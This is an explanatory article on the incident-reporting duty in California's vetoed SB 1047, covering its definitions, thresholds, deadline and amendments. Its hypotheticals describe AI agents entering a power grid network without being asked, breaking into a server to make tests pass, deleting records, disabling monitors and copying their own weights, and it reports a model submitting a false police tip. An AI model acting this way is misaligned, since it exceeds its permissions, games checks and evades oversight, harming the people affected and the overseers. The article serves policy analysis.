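# Seventy-two-hour AI safety incident reporting in California's SB 1047

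## SB 1047 and its duty to report incidents

SB 1047, in full the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on February 7, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI laws. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations opposed it. The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the final text on August 28, and the Senate followed on August 29. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

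Section 22603(g) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a company that had trained a very large model to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" affecting that model, or a copy under the company's control, to the state Attorney General within 72 hours. The 72 hours would have begun when the company learned of the incident or of "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. The bill defined an incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe in one of four ways, such as the theft of a model, even if no catastrophe occurred.

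The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an April analysis of the bill, describes a planned Frontier Model Division within the state's Department of Technology that would have received the incident reports and published them in anonymized form. Legislators later removed the Division, along with the plan to publish the reports. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show the Attorney General replacing the Division as recipient. The 72-hour limit was in the April version and remained in the final version.

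### Which models and which companies

The duty to report fell on developers of "covered models". A model was covered if its training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and used computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer had to reasonably estimate that cost. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a June 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, put the most advanced models of the day at roughly a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, so no model known at the time would have been covered.

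In an argument quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Wiener defended counting operations on the grounds that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computation used to train it, even if performance on any single task is harder to predict. Safety tests on models of about 10^25 operations had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities, and nobody could rule out such capabilities in the next generation without testing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold as the bill. A coalition of business groups replied that size is a poor measure of risk, because a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. Newsom raised this objection again in his veto.

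From January 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the threshold for the number of operations by regulation. It could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, which was adjusted only for inflation. In *Guide to SB 1047*, a sympathetic clause-by-clause reading, the blogger thezvi expected 10^26 operations to cost less than $100 million by that date. If so, the cost threshold would have become the harder one to meet, and the agency could have narrowed the bill's reach but not widened it.

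A company could also come under the bill by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and counted as its developer. Otherwise, the developer was whoever performed the initial training. A company that only built an app on another company's model did not have to report incidents.

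The bill called copies and lesser modifications of a covered model "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies, copies altered by means other than fine-tuning (such as removing safeguards), copies with a limited amount of fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found a loophole in an earlier draft, which exempted derivatives from most duties without requiring that they belong to someone else. A developer could have copied its own model onto different machines and claimed that the copy was exempt. The committee's amendments made developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives.

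In the final text, the clause on limited fine-tuning covers only fine-tuning that uses up to 3 × 10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million. Read literally, it excludes cheaper fine-tunes, which are also too small to create a new covered model. The June version had no cost condition here, so the gap is probably a drafting error, and thezvi read the bill as leaving the original developer responsible for cheap fine-tunes. The gap would have been awkward given OpenAI's statement, cited by the Assembly committee, that its models begin to change their behavior after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). The committee compared this with a leaked, unconfirmed figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's original training.

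A model's "weights" are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's help or knowledge. The White House called the weights "the most essential part of an AI system" in its summary, reproduced by the Senate Judiciary Committee, of the voluntary safety commitments that seven leading AI companies made to it in July 2023. A developer cannot recall leaked weights, which helps explain why the bill listed their theft or escape among the incidents to report.

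### What the bill meant by critical harm

Every reportable incident had to raise the risk of a "critical harm", the bill's term for the disasters it aimed to prevent. A covered model or derivative had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, and the harm had to be of one of these kinds:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
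- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight, where its conduct led to death, great bodily injury or loss of property and would have been a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence in a human;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

SB 1047 did not set a number for "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information provided by a model if an ordinary person could reasonably have found that information in public sources other than such models. It also excluded harm from a larger piece of software to which the model had not materially contributed, and harm that did not stem from the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model.

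The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, considered the $500 million figure "remarkably high" and very hard to assess in preliminary testing. It asked Wiener to drop the figure, but he kept it. Incident reporting would have raised the same difficulty, because a developer would have had three days to judge whether a theft or malfunction had made a loss on that scale more likely.

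### The bill's other duties

Reporting was a small part of SB 1047. Before training a covered model, a developer had to put cybersecurity protections in place, be able to shut the model down fully, and write a safety and security protocol, with a redacted copy for the public. Before releasing the model, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and it could not release the model if that risk was unreasonable. Each year it had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It created a Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations and guidance, and provided for a public computing cluster named CalCompute. Most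 of the developer's other duties came due on a fixed date or before a planned step such as a release, but the incident report came due when something failed, so it could reach the Attorney General months before the next audit or annual statement.

### Why a state would want incident reports

The developer of a model is usually the first to know that it has failed, and sometimes the only one. If an intruder copies the weights, or a model evades a control during internal use, customers may not notice and there may be no victim to complain. Without a duty to report, officials learn of such an event when the company announces it, an employee talks, or the press reports the consequences. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis with a June 2024 open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who complained that the companies had only "weak obligations"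 to share what they knew of the risks. The committee presented the bill as a way to strengthen those obligations. Some companies had already voluntarily promised governments information, but such promises set no deadline that a court can enforce. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes these promises and argues that nobody can respond well to new AI risks without current and reliable information about the systems.

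*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published after the veto, makes the fullest official case for incident reporting in California. It starts from the gap in knowledge between government and industry. Incident reports narrow that gap and can also reveal kinds of harm that legislators did not foresee. Several developers may share a weakness, and an agency that receives reports from all of them can spot the pattern and warn other developers. Federal agencies already collect such reports in other fields. Aircraft incidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, vehicle defects to the highway safety regulator, and bad reactions to vaccines to a system that two federal health agencies run. For AI, the nearest equivalent that the report describes is the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy countries.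 The monitor draws its cases largely from news stories, so it is of little use for failures that journalists have not heard about.

The same report cites some evidence suggesting that compliance with such systems is low even where reporting is mandatory, as with vaccine reactions. Criteria that are too broad can bury important reports under trivial ones, so it recommends starting with a narrow list of harms and widening it with experience. Reading the reports also costs money, and the estimate for the federal cybersecurity agency's mandatory scheme is billions of dollars over ten years. Cost is less of a concern for SB 1047, which would have drawn reports from a handful of companies, whereas the federal scheme covers critical infrastructure across the country. Underreporting is the more serious problem, because an Attorney General who relies on developers to report incidents has few ways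 of noticing a missing report.

### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether it operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He worried that the bill could harm innovation, and he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he allowed that a California-only approach might well be warranted.

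The governor's veto message does not mention incident reporting, so it raises no objection to the 72-hour deadline, the definition of an incident or the choice of the Attorney General as recipient. This silence is not an endorsement, since a governor must sign or veto a bill of this kind whole and need not comment on every clause. His criticism that the bill focused on large models does apply to the reporting duty, because the maker of a small but dangerous model would not have had to report to the state. His criticism that the bill covered even basic functions of large models hardly applies, because the developer of a large model doing routine work would have had nothing to report until some event raised the risk of a critical harm.

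Senator Scott Wiener replied, in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that voluntary commitments from industry "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the ...". On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that his administration had enlisted leading figures in the field to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Their working group wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Wiener told a legislative committee in 2025 that he had built parts of the report into his next bill, SB 53, according to a CalMatters transcript.

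Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that timely incident reports to government are "essential" and requires developers to make them. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which has a similar reporting duty.

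## What counted as an AI safety incident

Section 22602(c) of SB 1047 set a two-part test. To count as an "artificial intelligence safety incident", an event had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring", and it had to do so by means of at least one of four things. In the California Legislature's final text they are:

- a covered model or derivative "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user";
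- the theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- a "critical failure" of technical or administrative controls, including those that limit who can modify the model;
- unauthorized use of a model "to cause or materially enable critical harm".

An incident could be reportable under SB 1047 even if nobody was hurt. If an intruder copied the weights of a model that could help design a pathogen, the developer had an incident to report even if the intruder never ran the model. SB 53 later used a narrower definition. According to the 2025 summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

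The four routes kept the definition from covering everything that makes a catastrophe more likely. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), a supporter's summary, defines an incident only by the increase in risk, which is much broader than the bill's definition. Under that broader definition, a developer would have had to report its own decision to release a more powerful model if the release raised the risk. The bill did not count a planned release as an incident, because it involved no theft, accident, failure or misuse. Other sections of the bill governed planned releases.

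### What "demonstrably" required

Section 22602 defines fifteen terms but not "demonstrably". In ordinary use, the word means that someone can show a claim is true with evidence others can check, such as access logs, test results or records of the model's output, so an engineer's unease about a model would not have been enough.

The word "demonstrably" sets a standard of proof but no minimum for the increase in risk. If a developer could show that a leak had raised the yearly chance of a critical harm from one in a million to two in a million, the leak would be an incident on a literal reading, even though the risk was still tiny. An earlier draft used "materially increases" for one of the four routes, which would probably have excluded such a leak, but the final threshold does not use those words. A court might still have read in a minimum so that developers would not have to report trivial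 incidents.

In practice, the need for proof would have excluded more events than any minimum size. No AI model had ever caused a critical harm, so there were no accident statistics. A developer would have had to argue from what the model could do in tests and what the event allowed someone to do with it. If a model's weights were stolen, showing a demonstrable increase in risk would have been fairly easy if tests had already found a dangerous ability. It would have been much harder if the developer had tested badly or not yet tested, which would have rewarded developers for knowing less about their models. The bill's duty to test models before release would have reduced this problem but not removed it, because a thief could take the weights of a half-trained model that nobody had tested.

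An event can also reveal a risk without raising it. Suppose a model in a sealed test environment tries to switch off the software that monitors it, and fails. The model is as dangerous as it was the day before, but the developer now has reason to think it is more dangerous than previously believed. The attempt increased the risk if "risk" means what a well-informed person should estimate, but not if it means the actual danger. The bill does not settle which meaning applies. The verb "increases" fits the actual danger better, but the estimate better suits the purpose of an early warning to the state, since officials would want to hear about such a model before it got out of the test environment. The distinction matters a lot for misbehavior that the developer contains, but little for stolen weights, because a theft changes who can run the model and so raises the risk in either sense.

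### The ambiguity of "by means of"

The phrase "by means of", which joins the two parts of the test, can be read in two ways. If it modifies "increases the risk", the event itself must be one of the four listed things, such as a theft. If it modifies "a critical harm occurring", the event need only make it more likely that a critical harm will someday come about through a theft, even if no theft has taken place.

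If a criminal group got hold of the home addresses of the few employees who can unlock a model's weights, someone would be more likely to steal the weights and cause a disaster with them, even though nothing had been taken and no control had failed. The leak counts as an incident only if "by means of" describes the harm rather than how the event raised the risk.

Readers in 2024 interpreted the definition differently, apparently without noticing. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, paraphrased it as covering events that increase the risk "that critical harms will occur by means of" the four listed things, so that "by means of" describes how the harm would occur. In his guide to the bill, thezvi took an incident to mean that "one of these happened".

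The grammar supports the law firm's paraphrase, since "by means of" comes straight after "occurring". The last item on the list supports it too, because it would be odd to require an unauthorized use that causes critical harm and then ask whether that use had raised the risk of critical harm. The bill's history supports the other reading. Until June 2024 the definition simply listed the four events as incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which added the general risk threshold, presented its recasting of the bill around critical harm as a simplification. The duty also applied to incidents "affecting" a model, which fits an actual theft better than the prospect of one. Legislators probably meant that one of the four events had to happen, though a cautious developer might still have reported the leaked addresses.

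### Behavior that no user requested

Taken alone, the clause on autonomous behavior is very broad. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer) routinely does things that no user specifically requested, such as making a backup before editing a file, installing a missing program, or retrying a failed step by another method. The clause does not require the behavior to be harmful, forbidden or even surprising, so only the risk threshold limited which of these actions counted as safety incidents.

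Suppose a developer leaves a model running overnight to maintain some software. Without being told to, the model uses an old password to enter a regional electricity company's control network and sets up a way to get back in. Staff notice in the morning and cut it off. This would have been an incident because the model acted on its own, and the network logs would provide evidence that its access to the grid made a destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure more likely. Now suppose the same model, told to tidy up a retailer's test files, also deletes the retailer's customer records, at a cost of $2 million. Although this deletion was also unrequested and did real damage, it would not have increased the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The developer would not have had to report it, unless it took the deletion as evidence that the model might do the same to a hospital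 network or a bank.

The word "request" is also ambiguous, because users often give an agent a goal and leave the method to it. If a user asks an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent breaks into the server that holds the test answers, the user requested the result but not the break-in. The break-in would most naturally count as "other than at the request of a user", because otherwise any broad instruction would excuse whatever followed from it. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting the break-in could still have argued that the user's request covered it.

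The clause on autonomous behavior did not cover behavior that someone had requested, however dangerous it was. If safety testers told a model to try to escape from a test machine and it succeeded, the model would have been doing what they asked. The same would be true if a criminal told a model to attack a water company, and that event would have had to qualify as unauthorized use to count as an incident.

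### Weights stolen, leaked or misused

The six events in the clause on weights overlap, so a developer would have found it hard to avoid reporting by arguing over definitions. An employee who leaves with a copy he was allowed to handle may not have gained "unauthorized access", but he has misappropriated the weights. "Escape" presumably covers a model that copies its own weights to a machine outside the developer's control.

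A clear case would be the theft of a model's weights from a developer whose own tests had found that the model, without safeguards, gave usable help with a nerve agent. The thieves could remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored, and the tests show that it could then give them that help, so the theft demonstrably increases the risk. But suppose a contractor opens the folder holding the weights without permission, and the logs show that he only looked at the file names and copied nothing. That is unauthorized access, but it is not a safety incident because nobody outside the company can do anything new as a result.

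If the logs for that hour were missing, the question would be much harder, because the developer could neither show nor rule out that someone had stolen a copy of the weights. Arguably the gap itself increases the risk, since the chance that a stranger has the weights is no longer close to zero. But "demonstrably" is an awkward standard to apply when the main feature of the event is a lack of evidence, and skilled thieves tend to leave little evidence.

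The clause covered only model weights. Stolen training code and data might enable a rival to build an equally dangerous model, but the theft would have been reportable only if some critical control had also failed. Publishing weights on purpose, as developers of open models do, did not count as an "inadvertent release".

### Failed controls

A technical control is hardware or software, such as a filter that blocks questions about weapons. An administrative control is a rule people are supposed to follow, such as requiring two employees to approve any change to a model. Under the bill, the "critical failure" of either kind could count as an incident, but the bill did not define "critical". The word might refer to how badly the control failed or how important the control was.

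Suppose a faulty update disables the filter that stops a public model from helping with biological weapons. Nobody notices for nine days, and in that time the model gives several users detailed help that they could not have found elsewhere. This is an incident under any reading of the definition, because the filter was important and failed completely. The developer would have had no duty to report the failure if the update had disabled only the filter for obscene language, even if that failure had been just as complete and far more embarrassing.

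The risk threshold makes the missing definition of "critical" less important. A failure that demonstrably raises the risk of mass casualties is hard to describe as not critical, and any other failure was not reportable anyway. The word could still have made a difference where a developer used several layers of defense. If one of three independent filters failed and the other two held, the risk would have risen by some amount, but the developer could argue that the failure was partial and therefore not critical.

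Jailbreaks would have caused more arguments. A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. A method that reliably got a model to help with weapons would look like a critical failure of a technical control, but a prompt that once got a risky paragraph out of a model probably would not. The bill offers no way to sort the many cases in between.

### Unauthorized use

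The last item on the list repeats part of the threshold. An event had to increase the risk of a critical harm by means of an unauthorized use of a model "to cause or materially enable critical harm". If "to cause" means that the use did cause the harm, the item applies only after a catastrophe, which the Attorney General would probably already know about. The item covers more if "to cause" describes the user's purpose, because a failed or unfinished attempt would also have counted. That reading fits a definition based on risk.

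Suppose an extremist group uses stolen login details to access a model, has it write code that can disable the pumps of a large city's water supply, and starts trying the code on the real system before the developer blocks the account. This is an incident on the purpose reading. A swindler who uses the same stolen login to write emails that cheat pensioners out of $3 million is also an unauthorized user and has done more harm so far, but his use of the model is not an incident on this reading because it has nothing to do with a critical harm.

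The bill did not define "unauthorized" either. The term must cover more than stolen accounts, or a paying customer could plan an attack without it counting as an incident. The most likely test is whether the use broke the developer's terms of service. Developers write those terms, so a company that permitted a dangerous use would have narrowed its own duty to report. The event could still have counted as an incident in one of the other three ways. For example, a model carrying out a permitted but reckless task might well have done something nobody requested.

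According to thezvi, legislators added "materially" to this clause in August to make clear that the model had to matter to the outcome, not just contribute slightly. He thought courts would probably have read the bill that way anyway. The definition does not require the event to be the developer's fault for failing to take reasonable care, although he described it as if it did. The closest provision in the bill excludes harms that did not stem from the developer's own handling of the model, which is a test of cause rather than blame. A developer with excellent security would still have had to report the theft of its weights by a foreign intelligence service, and rightly so, because the state would need to know about the theft whoever was at fault.

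### How the definition of critical harm narrowed all four routes

A developer deciding whether to report an incident would have had to identify the catastrophe it had made more likely. Deleting customer records or swindling pensioners would have been too small a harm to count. The definition of critical harm also had exclusions. If a filter failed and a model explained chemistry found in any university textbook, the failure would not have counted, because the information was already public.

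The exclusion for public information replaced a broader one. Until June 2024, the bill covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that this might exempt a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since its maker could just as easily have used a knife. The committee narrowed the exclusion to information that was already public, but admitted that this was still imperfect because another advanced AI might have put the information online. The final text partly addresses this by counting only information available from sources other than covered models and their derivatives.

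The definition changed similarly for cyberattacks. In the committee's version, any cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage was a critical harm if a model had caused or enabled it. In the final version, the model had to carry out the attack or give precise instructions for it. If a hacker had used a stolen account to get general advice on which power stations to study, that would have been an incident, if at all, only under the category of other grave harms of "comparable severity". Legislators presumably kept that category because it could cover a disaster nobody had foreseen, but it also meant that a developer could not draw up a complete list of the harms to watch for.

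### How the definition changed during 2024

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between March 20 and August 22, according to the dates on the enrolled copy. The bill first defined an incident through a list of events, with no general risk threshold. Early drafts relied instead on the concept of a "hazardous capability", a model's ability to enable one of the listed catastrophes.

| Version | Required increase in risk | Unrequested behavior | Weights and controls | Unauthorized use |
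|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | None | "Sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" | Any covered model, but only controls on access to a hazardous capability | Of a hazardous capability |
| April 8 | None | As in February | Any controls, but only for models that the developer had not declared safe | As in February |
| June 5 | For unrequested behavior only | Any behavior that materially raised the risk of a hazardous capability being used | As in April, with a new name for the safety declaration | As in February |
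| June 18 (committee) | For all four routes | Any behavior | Any covered model | Of a covered model to cause or enable a critical harm |
| Final | For all four routes | Any behavior, derivatives included | Derivatives included | Derivatives included; "materially enable" |

The clause on unrequested behavior changed the most. In the February and April 8 versions, it covered only a model that engaged in "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior". The April 16 amendments added a condition that the behavior "materially increases the risk of a hazardous capability being used". The words "a sustained sequence of unsafe" were gone by the June 5 version. Legislators cut them on April 16, April 30 or May 16, most likely on April 16, when the new condition began to serve the same purpose.

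The change shifted the test from the nature of the behavior to its consequences. The February wording might not have covered a single command that opened the gates of a dam, which would have been unsafe but hardly a sustained sequence. An agent that spent a week ignoring its instructions and breaking things in a harmless test environment fitted the February wording but would probably not have met the later test of risk.

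The June committee amendments broadened the reporting duty for weights and controls in one way and narrowed it in another. Until then, a developer had to report every theft of weights, even if it did not increase risk, unless the developer had declared the model free of hazardous capabilities. The bill first called this declaration a "positive safety determination" and, from April, a "limited duty exemption". The committee abolished it, partly because developers had to make it before training, so the theft of any covered model's weights could now be an incident. But the theft now had to demonstrably increase risk. Having the developer judge the risk after an event is better than having it predict the risk before training, although the developer makes the decision in both cases.

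The same amendments introduced the duplication in the clause on unauthorized use. In earlier drafts, the clause covered unauthorized use of a hazardous capability and did not mention harm. The committee replaced the term "hazardous capability" with "critical harm," so the harm appeared in both the threshold and the clause.

### Objections to the definition

On March 26, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and seven other trade associations wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee to oppose the bill. Their letter (CalChamber, 2024) called the term "AI safety incident" vague and singled out the clause on a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior. The bill did not define "unsafe", so developers would have to guess whether an event was reportable. The groups also argued that the definition was incompatible with open-source models because a developer would have to monitor everything that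 other people did with its model.

A week later the Senate Judiciary Committee conceded part of the general point. Its analysis called the bill's language on developers' obligations "arguably overly vague" and noted that many of the definitions and standards relied on what was "reasonable". This criticism concerned the bill as a whole, not the definition of an incident. Wiener promised to keep working on the wording. The committee wanted concrete benchmarks so that developers would know their obligations and prosecutors could enforce them, but it accepted that exact rules are hard to write for a technology that changes so quickly.

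In response to CalChamber's complaint about "unsafe," the amendments removed the word. The new definition was still vague, but "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" was more useful to developers because it at least pointed to a list of catastrophes and required evidence, while "unsafe" didn't indicate what kind of danger to look for. The final bill gave no official body the clear task of explaining the definition. The Assembly committee's June version would have had the Frontier Model Division issue guidance on which AI safety events were likely to amount to a state of emergency, but the Division was dropped from the bill in August. The Attorney General and, eventually, a court would probably have had to decide what "critical failure" meant.

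CalChamber got most of what it wanted on open-source models. For derivatives of a model, which included unmodified copies as well as modified versions, the June 5 amendments limited the reporting duty to those in the developer's "custody, control, or possession", and the final bill kept it limited to those the developer controlled. A developer that had published its weights would therefore not have had to monitor what others did with the copies they downloaded.

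The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the bill discriminated against startups, because the developer of an original model had to report any safety incident while "derivative models", which it said large companies favored, faced different standards. The objection had some merit against the early drafts, which mostly exempted derivatives, but much less against the final definition, which covered both original and derivative models. Few startups could also have spent $100 million on computing power to train one model.

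The same group also told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill made developers guard against "imagined threats" with "no basis in reality". If that were true, hardly any event could demonstrably raise the risk of a critical harm, and the duty to report would have placed almost no burden on developers. The committee replied that leading researchers and the heads of AI companies had publicly warned of catastrophic risks. Their warnings support having a duty to report, but they would not have helped a developer prove that a particular failure had made a catastrophe more likely.

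Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, won many of the August amendments. In a letter to Newsom that month, Anthropic (2024) listed "overly short notice periods for incident reporting" among the problems that remained. This complaint concerned the deadline rather than what counted as an incident. The company expected the burden to be manageable if the state implemented the bill judiciously.

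## When the 72 hours began, who reported and what the report contained

Under the California Legislature's final text, the 72 hours began when a company knew of an incident or reasonably believed that one had occurred, so they could begin before anyone at the company was certain.

Reasonable belief would usually have come before knowledge, because investigators tend to have good grounds for suspecting a theft before they can prove it. The two would have come together only in sudden cases, such as a thief posting the weights online. Some summaries of the bill left out reasonable belief. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the deadline as 72 hours from learning of the incident, and so did the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to a later version. A compliance officer who relied on either could have reported days late.

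### What made a belief reasonable

The test depended on the facts a company had, regardless of what it concluded from them. If the logs contained clear evidence of a theft, managers could not have postponed the deadline by calling the event an "anomaly" until the lawyers had met. The bill did not define "reasonable belief", which ordinarily means more than a hunch and less than proof, so there was much room for disagreement about whether a company had met that standard.

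The bill also did not say whose knowledge counted as the company's. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work and ought to pass on. The 72 hours might therefore have started when a security engineer learned of an incident, well before the general counsel heard about it.

The 72 hours would have begun only when someone at the company learned the relevant facts. The reporting duty set no deadline for investigating, so a developer could have kept poor logs, or taken a month to open them, without starting the 72-hour period. The bill separately required reasonable cybersecurity protections, and the Attorney General might have used that requirement against a company with bad monitoring.

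The belief also had to cover the whole definition of an incident, including the demonstrable increase in the risk of a critical harm. A developer that had not yet tested its model for dangerous abilities could be sure that someone had copied the weights but have no grounds for thinking that the theft made a critical harm more likely. In that case, the 72 hours might have started only when the developer got the test results.

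The clause was also ambiguous. It set the deadline at 72 hours from learning of the incident "or" 72 hours from learning facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred, so a developer could have argued that meeting either deadline was enough. That reading would make the reasonable-belief trigger pointless, since nobody becomes certain of a theft before having grounds to believe it happened. A court would almost certainly have enforced the earlier deadline.

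### A suspected theft, step by step

In a hypothetical May 2026, SB 1047 is in force. A developer's tests have already found that its model, without safeguards, gives usable help with a biological weapon. An intruder then steals the model's weights.

| Date and time | Event | Effect on the 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, April 30, 2 a.m. | The intruder copies the weights | None, because the developer knows nothing |
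| Monday, May 4, 9 a.m. | Monitoring software flags the transfer as unusually large | Probably none, if such alerts usually turn out to be backups |
| Tuesday, May 5, 3 p.m. | Investigators find that the transfer matches the size of the weights, went to an unknown server and used the login of an employee who was on a plane | The clock starts, because a belief in theft is now reasonable |
| Thursday, May 7, 11 a.m. | A forensics firm confirms that a complete copy left the network | None, because the clock is already running |
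| Friday, May 8, 3 p.m. | The deadline passes | The Attorney General must have the report |

The developer and the Attorney General could easily have disagreed about Tuesday as the starting point. If that server never made large transfers, the Attorney General could have argued that Monday's alert was enough, which would put the deadline at 9 a.m. on Thursday, two hours before the forensics firm finished. The developer might have answered that the login proved little until the firm had ruled out a harmless explanation, which would put the deadline at 11 a.m. on Sunday. The deadlines are 74 hours apart, so the choice of starting point could have mattered more than the length of the period. A careful developer would have kept a record of what its investigators knew and when.

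The bill set the deadline in hours, with no exception for weekends or holidays. If the investigators had made their discovery on a Friday evening, the company would have had until Monday evening to report it.

### The delays that the deadline did not limit

SB 1047 gave a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it had a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The bill did not limit the time before that point. In the example, the intruder has the weights for more than four days before the first alert, and another 30 hours pass before the 72 hours begin. The bill also set no deadline for the Attorney General to acknowledge a report or act on it.

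A real case from 2026 had a much longer delay before detection. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information on unsolved murders. Posing as a possible witness, it claimed to recall someone near the scene who matched "the description". According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

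Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police nine days later, on October 7, which is also the date in the police statement quoted in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). A 72-hour limit would have cut the nine days to three, and the police would still have learned of the tip 75 days after it arrived. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, and most of that delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip.

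The delay did little damage because the police system had flagged the tip as spam and homicide investigators never received it. If detectives had pursued it, they could have spent more than two months on a false lead before a reporting deadline began to run.

SB 1047 would not have required a report of the tip, since a false lead in one murder case does not raise the risk of mass casualties. The bill also did not require developers to warn those affected by an incident. A report to the California Attorney General would not have reached the Philadelphia police unless someone forwarded it. Anthropic contacted the affected organizations directly. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers several kinds of misbehavior, the company writes that some cases involved websites of federal, state and local agencies, and that it notified each agency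 and briefed the White House.

### Whose incidents counted

A developer had to report incidents affecting its covered model "or any covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". The bill did not define control. The wording in the June 5 version, "custody, control, or possession", was broader, since a company can possess a copy it does not control. The difference in wording does not matter for most copies. A harder case is a copy that a cloud company runs on its own machines under license. The developer does not possess that copy, but probably controls it if the contract lets the developer update or withdraw the model.

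A developer would have had to report the theft of its model's weights because the theft affected its own model. The thief's copy, however, would have counted as a derivative that the developer no longer controlled. If the thief used that copy to attack a power company three months later, the developer would not have had to report the attack, even if it recognized its model. The Attorney General would have known about the theft but might not have learned about the attack.

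Copies of openly published weights were outside the developer's control once other people had downloaded them. The section-by-section guide makes this point only about the duty to be able to shut a model down, but the bill used the same words for reporting, and a court would probably have read them the same way. The developer would still have had to report an incident affecting the copy it ran for its own customers. If someone found a reliable way around a published model's safeguards, the developer would have had to report it only if the same method worked on its own service.

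A customer's fine-tuned copy is more complicated, because the answer depends on where the copy is and what it cost:

- If the customer fine-tunes the model through the developer's own service and the new weights stay on the developer's machines, the developer appears to control the copy and would have to report.
- If the customer downloads the weights and fine-tunes them for less than $10 million on its own machines, nobody has to report. The original developer has no control over the copy, and the customer is not a developer.
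- If the customer's fine-tuning is large enough to create a new covered model, the customer must report incidents itself.

The exemption for small fine-tuners was deliberate. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a policy lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, described it as a permanent protection for open-source work that no agency could change. The exemption also meant that a cheap but dangerous modification of a downloaded model could go wrong without anyone having a duty to tell the state. The drafting gap for cheap fine-tunes extended to those on the developer's own machines, because a developer could have denied that a customer's $5,000 fine-tune was a derivative at all.

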